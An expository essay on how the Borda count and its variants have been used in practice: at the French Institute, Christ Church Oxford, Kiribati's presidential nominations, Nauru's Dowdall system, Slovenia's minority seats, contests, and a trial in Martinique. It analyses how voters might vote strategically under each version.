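We can calculate how much a party would gain from burying a rival or adding clones, but not how often people would do it. That depends on what voters know and how well they organise, so we have to look at actual elections. Few have used the Borda count. A French learned society used it around 1800, legislators in Kiribati used a version of it until 2002, and Nauru and Slovenia use versions today. According to *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, no political election in the United States has used one.

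### The French Academy

Under the Academy of Sciences' royal rules before the Revolution, only the 12 honorary members and the 24 pensioners could vote in every election (Aucoc, *L'Institut de France*, 1889). To fill a pensioner's place, they sent the king three names, one of them from outside the Academy. Brian thinks Borda and Condorcet had the Academy's votes in mind when they wrote about elections with surprising results.

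Borda's method came into use only after the revolutionary government abolished the old academies in 1793. The National Institute replaced them two years later, and its First Class took over the work of the Academy of Sciences. Members ranked the candidates in order of merit, and the point totals decided who was elected. Barnett reports that Napoleon Bonaparte won his seat in the Institute this way.

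Accounts differ on when the Institute used the method. Barnett says the Institute adopted it in 1795. Stefansson (1991), in *Borda's method applied*, worked from the regulations and minutes and says it was used from 1796 until Napoleon had it abolished in 1803. Royal Holloway's *Jean-Charles de Borda* takes its dates from a 1919 biography by Jean Mascart, which puts the adoption around 1797–98 and the end by 1799–1800.

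Stefansson's dates are probably the most accurate, because they match the legal record. Aucoc lists a law of 4 April 1796 that organised the Institute and a decree of 23 January 1803 that reorganised it. Mascart's end date may reflect Napoleon's March 1800 request for a review of the voting system.

The review went to Pierre Daunou, the historian and politician who had originally recommended Borda's method. In his report of July 1801 he turned against it, repeating Condorcet's objection that the order of two candidates can change with the number of other candidates and the places voters give them. Barnett thinks that Daunou misunderstood Borda's pairwise method but that his criticism of the ordinary count was fair. *Daunou's voting rule and the lexicographic assignment of priorities* (Barberà, Bossert and Suzumura, 2019) describes Daunou's own rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there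 is one. Otherwise it removes any Condorcet losers and holds a plurality vote among the rest. Barnett says the Institute continued for a time to use Borda's points for some kinds of election.

Manipulation seems to have been another reason for the change. Laplace, a member of the Institute, rejected the method because it was so obviously open to manipulation, according to Balinski and Laraki (2011). Borda's famous reply, "My scheme is intended only for honest men", is harder to trace, since Barnett quotes it from Mascart's biography, which appeared 120 years after Borda's death. Even if the remark is genuine, it isn't evidence of how many members insincerely ranked rivals low, or whether they ever changed a result by doing so.

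Christ Church, Oxford, tried the method more briefly in 1873, when the mathematician Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed a version of the Borda count for choosing a new fellow. The fellows used it, noticed that its winner was not the Condorcet winner, and gave the fellowship to the Condorcet winner instead.

### How to score a short ballot

Daunou also worried about voters who leave candidates off their ballots, as Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, mentions. Every modern user of the Borda count has had to deal with this problem, either by requiring complete rankings or by deciding what a short ballot is worth. Here are two methods we met earlier and a third, the modified Borda count, for four candidates:

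| Scoring method | Ballot ranking A, then B | Ballot naming only A |
|---|---|---|
| No points for unranked candidates | A 3, B 2, C 0, D 0 | A 3, the others 0 |
| Unranked candidates share the points left over | A 3, B 2, C ½, D ½ | A 3, the others 1 |
| Modified Borda count | A 2, B 1, C 0, D 0 | A 1, the others 0 |

The *modified Borda count* gives 1 point to the last candidate a voter ranks, 2 to the one above, and so on, so voters who rank fewer candidates give fewer points in total.

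If a voter who mainly wants A to win submits a complete A-B-C-D ballot, all three methods put A ahead of B by 1 point, C by 2 and D by 3. If unranked candidates get nothing, the voter can help A more by naming only A, which puts A 3 points ahead of every other candidate. If every voter names only one candidate, the election becomes a plurality vote.

If unranked candidates share the remaining points, naming only A gives A a 2-point lead over each rival. Ranking A's strongest rival last gives A a 3-point lead over that rival, so burying is the better tactic. Under the modified Borda count, naming only A gives a lead of just 1 point. Ranking more candidates never reduces A's lead over anyone and usually increases it, so voters have a good reason to complete their ballots, though they can still bury a rival when they do. The modified count also puts voters who know only one candidate at a disadvantage,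 because their ballots count for much less than other people's.

Reilly notes that reformers have proposed modified versions of the Borda count for divided societies such as Northern Ireland and the Balkans. Ireland's Green Party has used the modified Borda count to elect its chairperson.

The scale also matters when ballots are incomplete. If a complete ballot gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and unranked candidates get 0, a ballot that ranks only A puts A 4 points ahead of every rival, while a complete ballot can put one candidate at most 3 points ahead of another.

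### Kiribati's presidential nominations

Kiribati, a Pacific island state, elects its president by plurality from candidates whom parliament nominates from among its members. From independence in 1979 until 2002, parliament chose the nominees with a four-place version of the Borda count. Each member ranked four candidates, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the candidates the member left unranked received none. The four candidates with the most points then stood in the national election.

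Reilly reports the nomination vote of 1991, using an analysis by Howard Van Trease. The first president had served the maximum number of terms, and four groups in parliament put forward two candidates each:

| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
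| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The government and Waaki ae Boou, a group of independents, had agreed to exchange lower preferences. Judging from the figures, most of their members seem to have ranked their own leader first and the other group's leader fourth, with the two minor candidates in between. All four of their candidates were nominated, while Tito and Tentoa, two of the country's most popular politicians, were excluded.

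Boanareke and Tinga were only there to fill places. They went home to their islands and did not campaign. Teannaki won, and the two of them together received less than 10% of the national vote.

Reilly calls this a clear case of strategic manipulation, which seems right, but the Borda points may not have been to blame. The 28 members who ranked Teannaki or Teiwaki first had 280 points to distribute, enough to give four candidates 70 each. The other 13 members could have given Tito at most 52 points, by all ranking him first.

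The alliance could also have taken all four nominations if each member had cast four equal votes, because its candidates would have had 28 votes each and nobody else could have had more than 13. With one vote per member, it could not have kept Tito out, because 28 votes spread over four candidates is only 7 each, and Tito had 10 first places. So the main problem was that a majority could influence all four nominations at once, which many other rules would also have allowed.

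An amendment to the law on presidential elections ended Kiribati's system on 18 October 2002, but *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations* still described it as current in 2025.

### Nauru's fractions

Nauru, another Pacific island state, has elected its parliament with points of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on since 1971. It had inherited transferable votes from Australia, but its Secretary for Justice, an Irishman named Desmond Dowdall, persuaded the cabinet to replace the transfers with simply adding up points. Reilly could not establish whether Dowdall had heard of Borda. The rule is now called the *Dowdall system*, and International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* includes it in its account of Nauru's electoral law.

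Voting in Nauru is compulsory. A ballot is valid only if it ranks every candidate, which avoids the problem of short ballots. When Reilly wrote, seven of the eight districts elected two members each and the other elected four. Most districts had only a few hundred voters, and there were no formal parties.

Because the steps are unequal, candidates with many first places do better than they would under the Borda count. Suppose 100 voters fill two seats with these ballots:

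| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 42 | A-B-C-D |
| 26 | B-C-D-A |
| 15 | C-D-B-A |
| 17 | D-C-B-A |

The Borda scores are B 194, C 173, A 126 and D 107, so B and C win the seats. With Nauru's points, the totals are B 57.7, A 56.5, C 50.5 and D 43.7, so A wins the second seat instead of C, although 58 of the 100 voters rank A last. Plurality would also elect A and B, because they have the most first-place votes.

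The political scientists Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman studied Nauru and Slovenia in *The Borda Count and its real-world alternatives* (2014). They place Nauru's rule between plurality and the Borda count, closer to plurality. By their estimate, about 30% of Nauru's elections would have had different results with true Borda points.

They also report a claim by Roland Kun, a member of Nauru's parliament, that factions run "buffer candidates" who do not expect to win. These candidates give a faction's supporters more names to rank above its main competitors, which lowers the competitors' totals.

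Nauru's points make this tactic less effective. Suppose again that A's supporters are a share p of the voters in an election for one seat, and that B's party runs c candidates whom everyone ranks in the same order, with B at the top. Each of A's supporters now puts A ahead of B by ½, and each of B's supporters puts B ahead of A by 1 − 1/(c+1). B therefore wins if

**p < 2c/(3c+1).**

If A has 60% support, B's party needs four candidates to win, compared with two under the Borda count. It can't win if A has more than two thirds support, however many candidates it runs, whereas the Borda count has no such limit. Kun's claim is about races for two or more seats, where the calculations are more complicated.

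Apart from Kun's statement, there is little evidence of how people in Nauru vote. Reilly found no sign of serious strategic voting in general elections, but he says there was hardly any evidence against it either. He expects manipulation to be rare in mass elections because voters would need to coordinate and have a lot of information. That argument is weaker in a district with a few hundred voters, many of whom vote according to family ties.

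Reilly also suggests that Nauru's long record of democracy may offer some support for the idea that the Borda count favours moderate candidates, but this evidence seems weak. Nauru's point system favours candidates with strong first-place support, and its democracy could have lasted for many other reasons. The voting rule also had limited influence on who governed. By one count, the government changed 16 times between 1968 and 2000, mostly in parliament between elections.

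### Slovenia's minority seats

Slovenia reserves two of the 90 seats in its National Assembly for the Italian and Hungarian minorities, and each minority elects its member by the Borda count. The Electoral Reform Society's *Borda Count* lists this as a current use. Members of the minorities also vote in the ordinary election, so these contests are separate from the competition between the main parties.

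Fraenkel and Grofman asked the legal scholar Jure Toplak why Slovenia had chosen the rule. He said that each minority has two or three interest groups, and that under plurality or majority voting one group would defeat the others. The Borda count was supposed to elect someone all the groups could accept.

For that to work, voters have to rank the candidates they could accept besides their favourite, but only about 42% rank a second candidate. On Borda's own scale of 3, 2 and 1, 100 complete ballots for three candidates would give 300 points for first places and 200 for second places. If only 42 of the 100 voters rank a second candidate, second places contribute 84 points, so the result depends much more on first choices.

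This could be strategy. Unranked candidates normally get no points, so voters help their favourite most by ranking nobody else. In 2008, unranked candidates got 1 point each, which made a short ballot slightly less powerful.

But voters may submit a short ballot for other reasons. Some may know only one candidate or dislike all the others equally. The law is also confusing. Slovenia's election act says a voter may vote for only one candidate, and Fraenkel and Grofman report some debate about whether this applies to the minority seats. To find out how many voters were being strategic, we would need to ask them.

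### Awards, contests and a trial

Borda-like points are much more common in awards and competitions, where a small panel votes. At Toastmasters speech contests, each judge gives 3, 2 and 1 points to their top three speakers and nothing to the rest. A judge can therefore deny the best speaker 3 points by leaving them off the ballot, which can easily decide a contest with only a few judges.

Publishing the ballots makes manipulation riskier. The Associated Press poll of American college football teams gives 25 points for first place, down to 1 for twenty-fifth, and anyone can look up how each journalist voted. A journalist who left out an obviously strong team would have to explain why. Publicity doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation, but organisers can also check the ballots. The Eurovision Song Contest gives 12, 10, 8, 7 and so on down to 1 point to the top ten songs. In 2022 its organisers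 replaced the points of six national juries after finding that they had ranked one another's songs suspiciously high, much as the two groups in Kiribati had traded preferences.

Researchers have also tested the Borda count alongside a real election. *An Experiment of two Voting Methods in Martinique* reports a trial at three polling stations in Fort-de-France during the first round of the 2017 French presidential election. Voters tried a four-place Borda rule and instant-runoff voting. Before any correction for who took part, Jean-Luc Mélenchon won under both and was also the Condorcet winner. The trial shows that voters can use such a ballot, but they had no reason to vote strategically because the trial could not affect who became president.

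### What the record can test

The theorems about the Borda count usually assume equal steps, complete ballots and a single winner. The three national systems depart from this in different ways:

| | Voters | Candidates ranked | Points | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiribati, 1991 | 41 legislators | 4 of 8 | 4, 3, 2, 1, then 0 | 4 |
| Nauru | A few hundred in most districts | All | 1, ½, ⅓ and so on | Usually 2 |
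| Slovenia | Members of one minority | As many as the voter likes | Equal steps for ranked candidates | 1 |

Slovenia comes closest, but most of its voters rank only one candidate. We can use these cases to check whether a theorem's assumptions are realistic, but not to confirm or refute the theorem itself, which holds whenever its assumptions do. Fraenkel and Grofman doubt that voters' rankings are sincere, or that we can predict how a rule will work from its mathematical properties alone.

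The evidence on manipulation is strongest for Kiribati, where the voters were professional politicians who knew one another and could make a deal. This evidence is a good reason not to use a four-place Borda count to choose several nominees in a parliament with organised groups, but we can learn much less from it about a large electorate choosing one person. To find out how common burying is in such elections, researchers would need complete ballots from a close election and a separate survey of what the same voters really thought of the candidates.
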